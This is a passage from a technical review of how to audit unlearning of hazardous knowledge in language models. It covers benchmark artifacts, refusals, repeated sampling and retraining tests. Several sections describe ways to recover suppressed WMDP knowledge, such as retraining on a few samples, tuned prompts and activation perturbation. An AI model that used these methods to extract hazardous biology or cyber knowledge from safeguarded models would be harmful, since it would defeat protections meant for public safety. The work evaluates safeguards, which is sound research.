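| Articles on wine-making | 65 | 65 | 25 |

The second row separates removal from topic suppression. The third separates topic suppression from general damage. An unchanged score there also shows that the training alone, whatever its subject, doesn't lower the beekeeping score. Real results will fall in between. If accuracy on the questions with deleted answers dropped from 65% to 35%, about three-quarters of the original fall would have happened without the facts. The runs must use the same number of updates and the same settings, because an auditor who retuned each run to get the lowest hazard score could lower it with almost any text.

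*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) comes close to this test. It compares the official WMDP forget documents with textbook-style text that a language model wrote about the same subjects. The synthetic text worked nearly as well as the official documents, and sometimes better. A much cruder corpus, made by having GPT-4o-mini list key facts about a keyword, gave comparable results on the cyber questions when RMU was applied to Mistral-7B, but did noticeably worse in biology with ELM.

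Xu and colleagues measured how closely corpora of these kinds match their subjects in *From Domains to Instances*. On their scale, where lower is closer, the official cyber documents scored 9.0, the textbook version 63.4 and the keyword version 84.3. If these are the same kinds of text, RMU can do about as well on cyber with documents that are much further from the subject. This fits topic suppression, but the synthetic text may well state some of the tested facts, since its purpose is to describe the subject. Searching it for the answers would make the comparison a proper test.

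### Why general vocabulary may matter more than facts

*RepSelect* suggests how a few documents, or even a list of words, could have so much effect. It applies principal component analysis to the vectors that several models compute while reading biology forget text, which consisted of short statements of hazardous facts. This standard method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

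The strongest directions carried general content. For Llama-3.2-3B, the authors passed each direction through the model's output layer, which converts a vector into a score for every word. The strongest directions gave high scores to broad terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and to common words such as "the" and "in". The sentences that best matched the weak directions tended to concern narrow details, such as one laboratory technique for one strain. If the text were about bees, the strong directions would presumably represent bees, hives and honey, and a weak one would represent the melting point of beeswax.

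Common unlearning methods act mainly on the strong directions. *RepSelect* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference, NPO and two related methods put 33–41% of the weight change it analyzed into the 50 strongest directions. Changing these directions affects every text that uses the subject's general vocabulary, including texts whose facts were not in the forget corpus.

The division between general and specific isn't clean. In another model, Qwen3-8B, one of the sentences most closely tied to a weak direction contains only the general fact that a bacterium causes whooping cough. The output layer gave no readable words for the weak directions, so the claim that they hold specific facts relies on fairly few example sentences. The weight-change figures also leave out RMU, the method behind most WMDP results, so they support this account more directly for gradient difference and NPO than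 for RMU.

*RepSelect* describes the strong directions as shared with the retain text, and in Llama-3.1-8B the top 50 account for 36% of the variation in ordinary biology text from the web. But the strong directions also best separate the forget text from the retain text. The top ten account for 19.3% of the variation in the forget text and 4.5% in the retain text, a ratio of more than four, compared with 1.4 for the weakest hundred analyzed. Both findings make sense if the strong directions represent the topic, which is present in ordinary biology text and more so in the forget text. A method that disrupts these directions would then do the most harm on text that most resembles the forget corpus. That would explain why Zephyr lost its virology but kept most of its college biology.

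### Mixing the topic into other questions

If words from the topic trigger the failure, adding them to an unrelated question should make the model fail there too. A model that has only lost some facts about bees can still solve an algebra problem that mentions a beehive. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that tests this in two ways.

The simpler way is to change one wrong option in an MMLU question, such as by replacing a wrong number in an algebra question with the name of a viral enzyme. The new option should be easy to rule out. After unlearning on the WMDP documents with RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy dropped from 61.0% on the original questions to 49.7% on the altered ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that RMU makes a model react to vocabulary, because missing facts about viruses could not make an algebra question harder.

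Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB showed no such drop, and several versions scored slightly higher on the altered questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forget terms so improbable that the model immediately rejects the option. Passing this test therefore doesn't rule out topic suppression, because a method may suppress the topic in a way that makes wrong answers easier to reject.

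BLUR's other test puts a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, such as a question about a virus followed by one about Euler's theorem. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retain question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply.

| Method, unlearning WMDP | Retain question alone | Combined with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
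| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Scores fell to a third or less when the forget question was present. In one case, a model unlearned with a version of gradient ascent could still give most of a theorem, with some stray symbols, when asked for it alone, but produced none of it in the combined prompt.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Hu and colleagues give no combined score for the original model. Any model may answer more briefly when given two questions, and in their published example the original model also changed its statement of the theorem. The low scores in the first column also suggest general damage. An auditor can correct for both problems by running the original model on the same prompts and by pairing each retain question with a harmless question from an unrelated subject. Only the extra loss from the forget question, compared with the harmless one, counts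 as evidence of topic suppression.

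## Testing whether only a question format was suppressed

Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on chemistry both before and after RMU, so it can still answer four-choice questions on at least one subject. But Li and colleagues trained the model to fail only on text like the biology and cyber documents, and chemistry questions may not resemble those documents closely enough to trigger the failure. An auditor has to ask for the same biology facts in other forms to find out whether the model can still give them when it doesn't have to pick a letter.

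### How a letter can hide an answer

Suppose the original model gives the right letter a logit of 4 and each wrong letter a logit of 1 on every beekeeping question. Unlearning then adds 5 to the logit for A on these questions. When the correct answer is B, the logits for A to D are 6, 4, 1 and 1, so the model answers A. It answers A on every other beekeeping question too, and scores 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread over the letters. But the logit for B is still three higher than those for C and D, and the model has lost none of its knowledge.

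An auditor can correct for a constant preference like this without knowing the right answers. Over the whole exam, the average logit is 6.75 for A and 1.75 for each of the other letters. Subtracting these averages from the logits on the question above leaves 2.25 for B and −0.75 for each of the other letters, so the model's answer is B again. If accuracy recovers after this correction, the low score came from the model's preference for one letter.

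Counting how often the model picks each letter before and after unlearning shows whether the correction is worth trying. It would have been worth trying on Gemma-2b-it, which answered A on most of the biology questions after RMU in Farrell and colleagues' tests. An even spread of letters rules out a simple preference for one letter, but it doesn't establish that the facts are gone, because a model with scrambled activations may pick letters more or less at random even if it still knows the answers.

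Letter scoring also hides nonsensical output, because it records an answer even when the model would have written a string of symbols. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, instead look for the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, which shows when a model would not have given a letter. If that happens often after unlearning, a score near 25% is weak evidence about what the model knows.

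In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. They then compared the probabilities Zephyr-7B gave to the text of the options instead of their letters. The table shows how often the model chose each option, in percent.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
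| After RMU | 9.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 62.5 |
| After NPO | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 94.2 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues take the NPO row as confirmation that the method forgets too aggressively and steers the model away from all four real options. The last column isn't reliable evidence of ignorance, though, because the fifth option is a short sentence of everyday words. A model trained to assign low probability to technical terms might prefer it to any technical answer, right or wrong. An auditor could test this by replacing the fifth option with an equally plain but irrelevant sentence, such as "The shop closes early on Sundays". If the model picks that nearly as often, it is avoiding technical vocabulary.

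### Scoring the text of each answer

Letter habits stop mattering if the model never sees any letters. O'Brien and colleagues converted the WMDP biology questions to a fill-in form, also called cloze, in which the model sees the question without the list of options. The testing program puts each possible answer after the question in turn and measures how well the model predicts its words. For the beeswax question, it would try "43 °C", then "63 °C", and so on. One way to write the score of an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens is

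$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token $a_i$ of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ corrects for length, because every extra token lowers the total and long answers would otherwise nearly always lose. Chance is still 25%.

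Some questions can't be converted because they make sense only when the answer choices are shown together, such as those with "all of the above" as an option or those asking which of the following is the most common. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 such questions, leaving 1,076 of the 1,273.

The change of form reversed the order of circuit breaking and data filtering, with filtering slightly ahead only on the fill-in questions. Since the filtered models had read far less of the hazardous text, part of the drop that circuit breaking produced on the four-choice test seems to be specific to that form. (The two tests don't use exactly the same questions. Scoring both forms on the questions they share would make the comparison cleaner.)

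A second result supports this. O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the models' internal activations to push them toward correct answers. This attack was surprisingly effective on filtered models with four-choice questions, but not with fill-in questions. The researchers speculate that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The question format can therefore raise a four-choice score as well as lower it.

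Fill-in scoring can also give misleading results. A model that assigns most of its probability to "145 °F" may give "63 °C" a low score even though it retains the fact. A familiar phrase can also score high after almost any question. An auditor can reduce this second problem by subtracting each answer's score without the question from its score with the question. The auditor also needs to run the fill-in test on the original model, because it may do much worse there than on the four-choice test, and only what it could answer before unlearning can count as lost.

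### Four forms of the same claim

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, compared several question forms directly. They took computer science papers from Dolma, a public text collection used to train the OLMo models, and had GPT-5 extract up to five claims from each. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions, two in each of four forms:

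- true/false statements
- assertion and reason, where the model judges whether each of two statements is true and whether the second explains the first
- four-choice questions
- fill-in-the-blank sentences

They checked the questions against OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's answers and discarded claims with too few valid forms, which left 170 claims from 76 papers. They then divided the questions into two forget sets that cover the same claims in different words. A model trained to forget the first set should also fail the second if it has lost the claims. A retain set contains questions about other content in the same papers.

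The table shows OLMo's error rates, in percent, after gradient difference on the first set.

| Question form | Trained questions | Other questions on the same claims | Retain questions from the same papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6 | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| Fill-in | 38.6 | 17.3 | 81.8 |
| Four-choice | 15.2 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

Errors fell sharply from the first column to the second in every form. Overall, the model failed 42% of the questions it had trained on and 11% of the others. The original model already failed about 11% of the others, so almost no forgetting carried over to new wording. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns without removing the claim. Both sets contain all four forms, so the suppression applies to particular questions rather than to a whole format.

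Error rates on different question forms are hard to compare directly because guessing can produce a different rate in each form. This complicates Paul and colleagues' reading of the first column as stronger forgetting on true/false and assertion questions, and their suggestion that the other two forms resist because they need deeper understanding. Guessing would give 75% errors on four-choice questions and 50% on true/false. It would also give 50% on fill-in sentences, which offer two phrases to choose from in the published examples. The 15% error rate on four-choice questions is therefore consistent with guessing on a fifth of them, whereas the 39% rate on fill-in sentences implies guessing on more than three-quarters.

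On true/false statements, the model did worse than guessing because it had learned to give the opposite of the trained answer, which it could do without forgetting the claim. The perfect score in the second column may have a related cause. The published sample claim comes with one true statement and one false one. If most of the true statements went into the first set and most of the false ones into the second, a model that had learned to answer "False" about these claims would fail the first set and pass the second. The reverse run is consistent with this, since training on the second set produced 50 errors in 101 statements there and only one error in the first set. The model made few errors on retain statements, so if it had this habit, it did not apply it to everything. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by including equal numbers of true and false statements in each set.

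The clearest case of format suppression is in the retain column. On other content from the same papers, the model made no errors on 129 four-choice questions but failed 94 of 152 assertion-and-reason questions. (The fill-in figure comes from only 11 questions.) Some of the assertion-and-reason failures predate the unlearning, but the overall error counts imply that at least 25 are new. Paul and colleagues observe that the model often labeled both statements correctly but answered that the reason did not explain the assertion, and they infer that unlearning damages its grasp of how facts relate. A simpler explanation is that training made the model less likely to give one standard answer, that the reason explains the assertion, wherever that answer was correct. Testing only with assertion-and-reason questions would have suggested a large loss of knowledge that the four-choice questions don't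 show.

Forgetting sometimes spread to the other forget set. The largest effect was in Llama-3-8B. After NPO with retain training on the first set, its exact-match accuracy on the second, a separate group of claims from retracted papers, fell from 76% to 13%. Its MMLU score also fell by almost 14 points, so general damage probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

Paul and colleagues also tested ten four-choice questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. The original model answered correctly in 227 of the 240 cases and the unlearned model in 114. Always picking the same letter would have given 60 correct answers, so the unlearned model was still using the content of the options. Ten questions are enough to detect a strong preference for one letter but not to estimate how much a model has forgotten.

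Their last check used 50 open questions without options. They measured the average negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. It rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after gradient difference, which suggests that the effect reaches free-form answers. They call the evidence preliminary. It also lacks a control, such as the same measurement on open questions about retained material, so the rise could reflect a lower probability for correct answers on all topics.

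### Open questions and repeated sampling

Asking an open question is closest to what an attacker would do, but the answers need grading. Reisizadeh and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B WMDP biology questions without the options and had another language model, o3-mini, compare each reply with the correct answer. The judge gave 3 to a reply that explicitly supported the correct answer, 2 to one with relevant knowledge that did not directly support it, and 1 to an uninformative one. In one published case, the model after RMU picked a wrong option, but its written reply contained much of the right answer.

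They also asked each question many times. Most tests take the model's single most likely reply, but deployed models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so a fact can surface in one reply and not in the next. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply out of $k$. If the grader marks each reply simply right or wrong, the estimate for one question is

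$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies the auditor collected and $c$ is how many of them were right. The fraction is the chance that $k$ replies picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model gives the melting point of beeswax correctly in 2 of 200 replies, leak@1 is 1%, but leak@128 is 87%. Collecting 200 replies to each of 200 WMDP questions took about an hour on NVIDIA A40 processors.

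The next table gives the results in percent for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors. A separate program judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. RULE, the researchers' own method, finds replies that still reveal the answer and adds them to the forget set for the next round of training.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
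| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues emphasize how steeply leakage rises with the number of replies, and they treat zero as the goal. But the retrained model in the last row, which never read about the forgotten authors, still gave an answer that counted as right on 62% of the questions within 128 replies. Many of TOFU's questions ask for a genre or a field of study, for example, which a model can guess correctly if it tries often enough. The fair measure of leakage is therefore the excess over the retrained model's score. For NPO, the excess is about 4 points with one reply and 12 with 128. Repeated sampling does reveal knowledge that a single reply misses, but much less than the raw figures imply.

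RULE scores far below the retrained model. A model that had simply lost the facts would guess right much more often than 4% of the time in 128 tries, so the RULE model has probably learned to avoid the correct answers. A developer may want this when any leak would be harmful, but it doesn't count as removal by Deeb and Roger's standard, because the model's errors still depend on the true answers.

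On WMDP biology, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU's leakage on four-choice questions rose with the number of samples. This is weak evidence that the model still had the knowledge, because random guessing would include the right letter at least once in 68% of cases with four tries, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. NPO's leakage stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples, which the researchers attribute to forgetting so aggressive that it disrupted the choice of an answer. Even random guessing would have raised the score, so the model must have given nearly the same letter each time it answered a given question.

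The open answers are better evidence, because blind guesses rarely match a technical answer. RMU showed almost no leakage when sampling stayed close to the most likely tokens, but when sampling ranged more widely, leakage rose clearly with the number of replies. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to have survived, though neither the letter score nor a single reply sampled close to the most likely tokens detected it. How much survived is uncertain, because a reply can earn the judge's middle grade with general biology that the model was supposed to keep. The results lack a comparison with a model that never learned the hazardous material, such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. NPO showed no leakage in open answers, but it wrote gibberish, so we can't tell whether it lost the facts or only the ability to write about biology.

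Rewording is a further source of variation, and a score from one phrasing should not stand for all of them.

### Refusals in open answers

A model can also fail an open question by declining to answer it. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how much refusal depends on the form of the question, using two models that had not undergone unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took all 3,668 WMDP questions, removed the answer options, and rewrote the questions that no longer made sense. They then asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%.

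Both models almost never refused four-choice questions, even those that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. Four-choice accuracy was roughly the same whether a model always, sometimes or never answered the open-ended version. The models had the knowledge, and the question format determined whether they would state it.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested parts of the prompt separately on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in four-choice form, and found that the options themselves were not the main cause of the difference. With the options but no instruction about format, the probability that Llama would begin a refusal was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a letter alone lowered it to about 0.05. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question did not prevent most of the refusals.

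They estimated which token the model was likely to output at each layer. In the four-choice form, Llama's prediction settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18 of its 32. In the open form, the first word of a refusal gradually became more probable from layer 11 to about layer 25. When they switched off the ten attention components that contributed most to the letters, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests that choosing a letter partly suppresses refusal, but the rise is small and Qwen showed no comparable effect.

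In an unlearning audit, a gap between four-choice and open scores therefore has at least two possible causes. If an unlearned model scores well above chance on four-choice questions but gets almost no open questions right, it may have learned to refuse the topic. The open score would then overstate how much the model forgot, and a low open score would be no better evidence of missing facts than a low four-choice score.

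Auditors should therefore record three outcomes for each open question: right, wrong and refused. Suppose the original model gets 45 of 100 open questions right and 45 wrong, and refuses 10, while the unlearned model gets 18 right and 22 wrong, and refuses 60. Accuracy over all the questions falls from 45% to 18%, which suggests substantial forgetting, but accuracy on the questions each model answered falls only from 50% to 45%. The second comparison assumes that each model would get the refused questions right about as often as the ones it answered. Epifantsev and colleagues' accuracy figures support this assumption for ordinary models, but unlearning could make it false. Scoring the text of each answer can check this, because the testing program supplies the words and the model cannot refuse.

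## Testing whether the specific facts are gone

Asking for a fact in more forms can reveal that a model still has it, but can't establish that the fact is gone, because an untried form might still bring it out. To show that it is gone, an auditor needs a definition of removal that refers to the model's weights, and a test that tries to recover the fact.

### A definition in terms of the weights

By Deeb and Roger's standard, the weights after unlearning must not depend on what the true answer was. Take their example of the World Health Organization, and imagine a second world in which it was founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a developer there trains and unlearns a model in the same way, and the method removes the year, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

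$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, treated as a random quantity, $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training (which depend on $Y$ because the training text does), and $U$ is the unlearning method. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the two years start out equally likely, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The weights carry the full bit if someone could always work out the year from them, about half a bit if the best possible method of reading them gave the right year 90% of the time, and nothing if that method did no better than a coin toss.

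This is a demanding standard. RMU changes only three layers. If the other layers hold any information about the founding year, the mutual information is above zero, whatever the model scores on a test.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, since there is only one world to train in. An auditor can only look for a procedure that gets answers out of the weights. Finding one proves that the information is there, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a better procedure might have worked.

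### Why linear probes found almost nothing

Li and colleagues tried one such procedure in 2024, using linear probes. A linear probe takes a model's activations at one layer and tries to predict something from a weighted sum of them, in this case which of the four answer options is correct. The researchers trained probes at every layer of the models unlearned with RMU, using half of the WMDP biology and cyber questions, and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially.

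A probe reads activations, though, and RMU corrupts the activations that reach the later layers, so a probe on those layers fails even if their weights still hold the facts. Deeb and Roger make the same point and note that other researchers have jailbroken RMU models on which probes fail.

Li and colleagues themselves wrote that because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". So they applied it to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and then trained the result normally on the cyber forget corpus. Its score on the cyber questions recovered. They considered such retraining outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that serves a model through an API can apply unlearning after all other training.

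That recovery alone doesn't show whether the facts had survived or the corpus had taught them again. Reteaching is not a very good explanation here, because the corpus contains only 10–15% of the answers, by the SHRED audit's rough estimate. But an auditor shouldn't have to rely on answers being missing from the corpus.

### Retrain on four fifths, test on the rest

Deeb and Roger's test avoids the problem by keeping the tested facts out of the retraining data. The auditor starts with facts that the model can recall, chosen so that learning some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. The auditor unlearns all of them, splits them at random into five parts, retrains the model on four and scores it on the fifth.

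Suppose a developer has made a model forget the answers to 200 unrelated beekeeping questions, and an auditor then retrains it on 160 of those answers. Learning that beeswax melts at about 63 °C doesn't reveal who invented the movable-frame hive. If the model starts to answer the other 40 questions correctly, it must have retained those answers. The unlearning method had hidden all 200 answers in the same way, so retraining on some of them also restored access to the rest.

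They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped into subjects with little in common
- a reduced version of WMDP
- invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model

Each part had 157 questions, which left 628 for retraining. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on false answers. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and scoring used four-choice questions. The main results come from runs that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

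They summarize each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the fifth part. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with four-choice questions can raise any model's score.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event years strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining still restored most of the "forgotten" years. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released.

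A recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when the facts are gone, because a model can still guess. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge would remain. The scores are also fairly rough, since a test of 157 questions is accurate only to within about eight points. Averaging two choices of the held-out part, as Deeb and Roger did, narrows that to 5.5 points, and rotating through all five parts would narrow it to 3.5.

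For the invented birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on false answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to what a model that knew none of them would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of extra training changes a model only superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. If so, TOFU and other benchmarks that first teach the model the facts to be forgotten may make unlearning look more durable than it is. However, they tested only one such set, and the result did not hold in an earlier version of the data, where a few names appeared twice with different birth years and retraining did recover the information.

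### Why only 785 WMDP questions were usable

WMDP as published doesn't suit this test. Many of its cyber questions follow a template, such as predicting what a piece of code will output, and a model retrained on some of these may get better at the rest. Other questions are near-duplicates. If one beekeeping question was about the melting point of beeswax and another about how hot a wax melter must get, a random split would often put one in the retraining set and the other in the test.

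Deeb and Roger therefore made WMDP-Deduped. They started with the 3,260 biology and cyber questions, leaving out chemistry because Li and colleagues had not tried to unlearn it. They removed skill questions by searching for typical phrases. To find duplicates, they converted each question and each answer to a vector with a program that places similar texts close together, and dropped questions whose similarity to others was above a cutoff. They then read pairs just under the cutoff to check that they concerned different facts.

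This left 785 questions, or 24%. Deeb and Roger set the cutoff very strictly and say that most of the questions they dropped were false positives, so the share dropped overstates the repetition in WMDP. They accepted a smaller test to be more confident that its questions were independent. The reduced set may be slightly unrepresentative, since questions about heavily tested topics were more likely to resemble others and be dropped.

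### Can retraining raise the score of a model that knows nothing?

The main objection to any test that retrains an unlearned model is that the retraining can add new information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raised this objection in June 2025. The paper trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 four-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although the model could not have known anything about these people beforehand.

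Some of that gain may come from how the questions were split. The set has ten questions on each author, and if questions about one author fell on both sides of the split, the model could use a novelist's birthplace to guess the themes of her books. The model may also have learned how the questions were written. Easley and Farquhar found that TOFU's wrong options are often easy to rule out, and practice on similar questions would make a model better at ruling them out.

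O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered text and mixed in documents about hazardous biology that another model had deliberately filled with errors. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge of the subject further, but scores on the WMDP biology questions often went up. False statements can't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarized the models with biological concepts and helped them exploit clues in the questions.

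How much this matters for Deeb and Roger's results depends on which facts were tested. For the birthdays, they ran the right control by retraining a model that had never seen any of them, and its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance. No such model exists for the real facts. On WMDP, retraining could teach a model to pick the longest option, which alone gets 46% of the full biology set right. Compared with an original model that scores 65%, a model that had none of the facts but picked the longest option would have a recovery rate of 71%, which makes 88% less impressive. The event years are safer evidence because every option is a year, so length doesn't help identify the answer.

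Another reply comes from an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, which the June 2025 paper itself describes. An RMU model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After training on just five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original model. That is a gain of more than 400 questions. Five passages can't contain that many answers, and no simple trick based on option length would reach 62%, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights.

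The paper makes a related objection to optimized prompts, which are strings of tokens that a program tunes until the model starts answering. A string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and recording the right option for 55% of the biology questions takes about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers. But Łucki and colleagues tuned theirs on fewer than ten questions, so it's hard to see how it could contain the answers to the others. A more worrying finding in the paper is that a prompt tuned on seven questions raised the score of an ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt that raises the score of a model with nothing to recover would also inflate the score of an unlearned one, so the auditor should try it on both.

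The result also depends on how the program scores the answers. In the paper's retraining experiments, accuracy returned to its original level when the model chose a letter, but not when the program compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Either the retraining had mainly improved how the models handle letters, or NPO was still suppressing the words in the answers. An auditor who reports both scores at least lets readers see that they disagree.

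*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that testers introduce as little information as possible and disclose how much they allowed. When the test involves retraining, a control model is more useful than a limit on the information introduced, because even a little training can teach a test-taking habit.

### What the split can't handle

An unlearning method might hide each fact separately, so that relearning some would not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep others. The knowledge was therefore certainly still in the first half, and the unlearning had to hide it person by person. Accuracy on the forgotten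 birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. So the test can work even when the hiding is selective, although it might still fail against a method that hides different facts in different layers.

Outside such artificial data, it is hard to ensure that facts are independent, because facts about one virus or one program tend to imply others. How similarly two facts are worded is only a rough guide to whether one implies the other. If a model that lacks all the facts is available, an auditor can check by retraining it.

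The design does not work at all for skills, so an auditor can't use it on the 881 skill questions in the cyber set. A model that relearns how to read assembly code from 80 examples can read the other 20, whether or not any of the skill had survived. The auditor could instead measure how much training restores the skill, but Deeb and Roger point out that this number means little without a baseline. If a model recovers in 200 steps, the auditor needs to know how many steps a model that never had the skill would have taken.

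### A method that holds up better

By late 2026 at least one method, from the paper *RepSelect*, does much better under this kind of test. RepSelect leaves alone the strong directions that carry a subject's general vocabulary and changes the weaker ones. The paper's evaluation follows Deeb and Roger's design and keeps only the WMDP-Deduped questions with short answers, 189 in biology and 298 in cyber. The forget text paraphrases the facts behind all of these questions. The attacker then trains the model for ten passes on the paraphrases for half the questions, and the paper reports the highest score the model reaches on the other half.

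That score is the average probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer. The table shows it as a percentage for Llama-3.1-8B on biology, with three milder attacks for comparison.

| Attack | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Retraining on the other half of the facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
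| Training on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Storing the weights at 4-bit precision | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After retraining, the NPO model assigns the correct answers 88% as much probability as the retrained original model does, and the RepSelect model assigns them 23% as much. Across three models and five datasets, two of which concern behavior instead of knowledge, the drop that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competing method.

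Every method had to stop before it changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by more than a small fixed amount. This restricted the competing methods, and RMU barely lowered the score within the limit. Even with a limit 30 times as large, every competing method left the score above 11% after retraining. RepSelect lowered it to 0.5%, though MMLU accuracy then fell from 71% to 49%.

The result is good evidence that retraining doesn't have to undo unlearning. It is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because nobody knows how much probability a model that never learned an answer would give to its words. It could be more or less than 3.8%. If it is more, RepSelect has taught the model to avoid these words, which would fail Deeb and Roger's definition. *RepSelect* also reports a check in which the model writes its own answers. After retraining, the original model's replies contained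 28.3% of the words in the correct answers, NPO's 25.2% and RepSelect's 16.9%, but the score for a model that never learned the facts is unknown here too. Comparing the probability of each correct answer with those of the three wrong options would help, because a model that had lost the facts should on average give the correct answer about the same probability as a wrong one.

### Models that never saw the material

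These tests lack a reference model that never learned the facts. For hazardous biology, the closest available are the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text, which scored about 40% on the four-choice WMDP biology questions. The model trained on strongly filtered text scored at chance on the fill-in version of the questions.

These models behave differently from unlearned ones when trained further. Two passes over the biology forget corpus, about 10,000 steps or 300 million tokens, taught them little. According to O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

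The cleanest comparison used Wikipedia text, which contains very little hazardous virology. Training on this text quickly undid the suppression that circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, had produced in the unfiltered model. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores. The knowledge that the unfiltered model recovered was therefore in its weights before this training.

Filtered models and models with circuit breaking also differ when the question comes with a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget corpus. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but the models with circuit breaking often failed. This is an easy test to run on any unlearned model, and a useful one because losing a fact shouldn't stop a model from reading it in a passage. The filtered models' success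 also shows a limit of removal as a safeguard, because an attacker can supply the missing documents.

For training on documents, the comparison answers the broadest form of the June 2025 objection, that a recovered score means nothing because any model's score would recover with more training. The filtered models' scores did not recover. The objection still has some force for training on test questions, because that teaches more about how to take the test.

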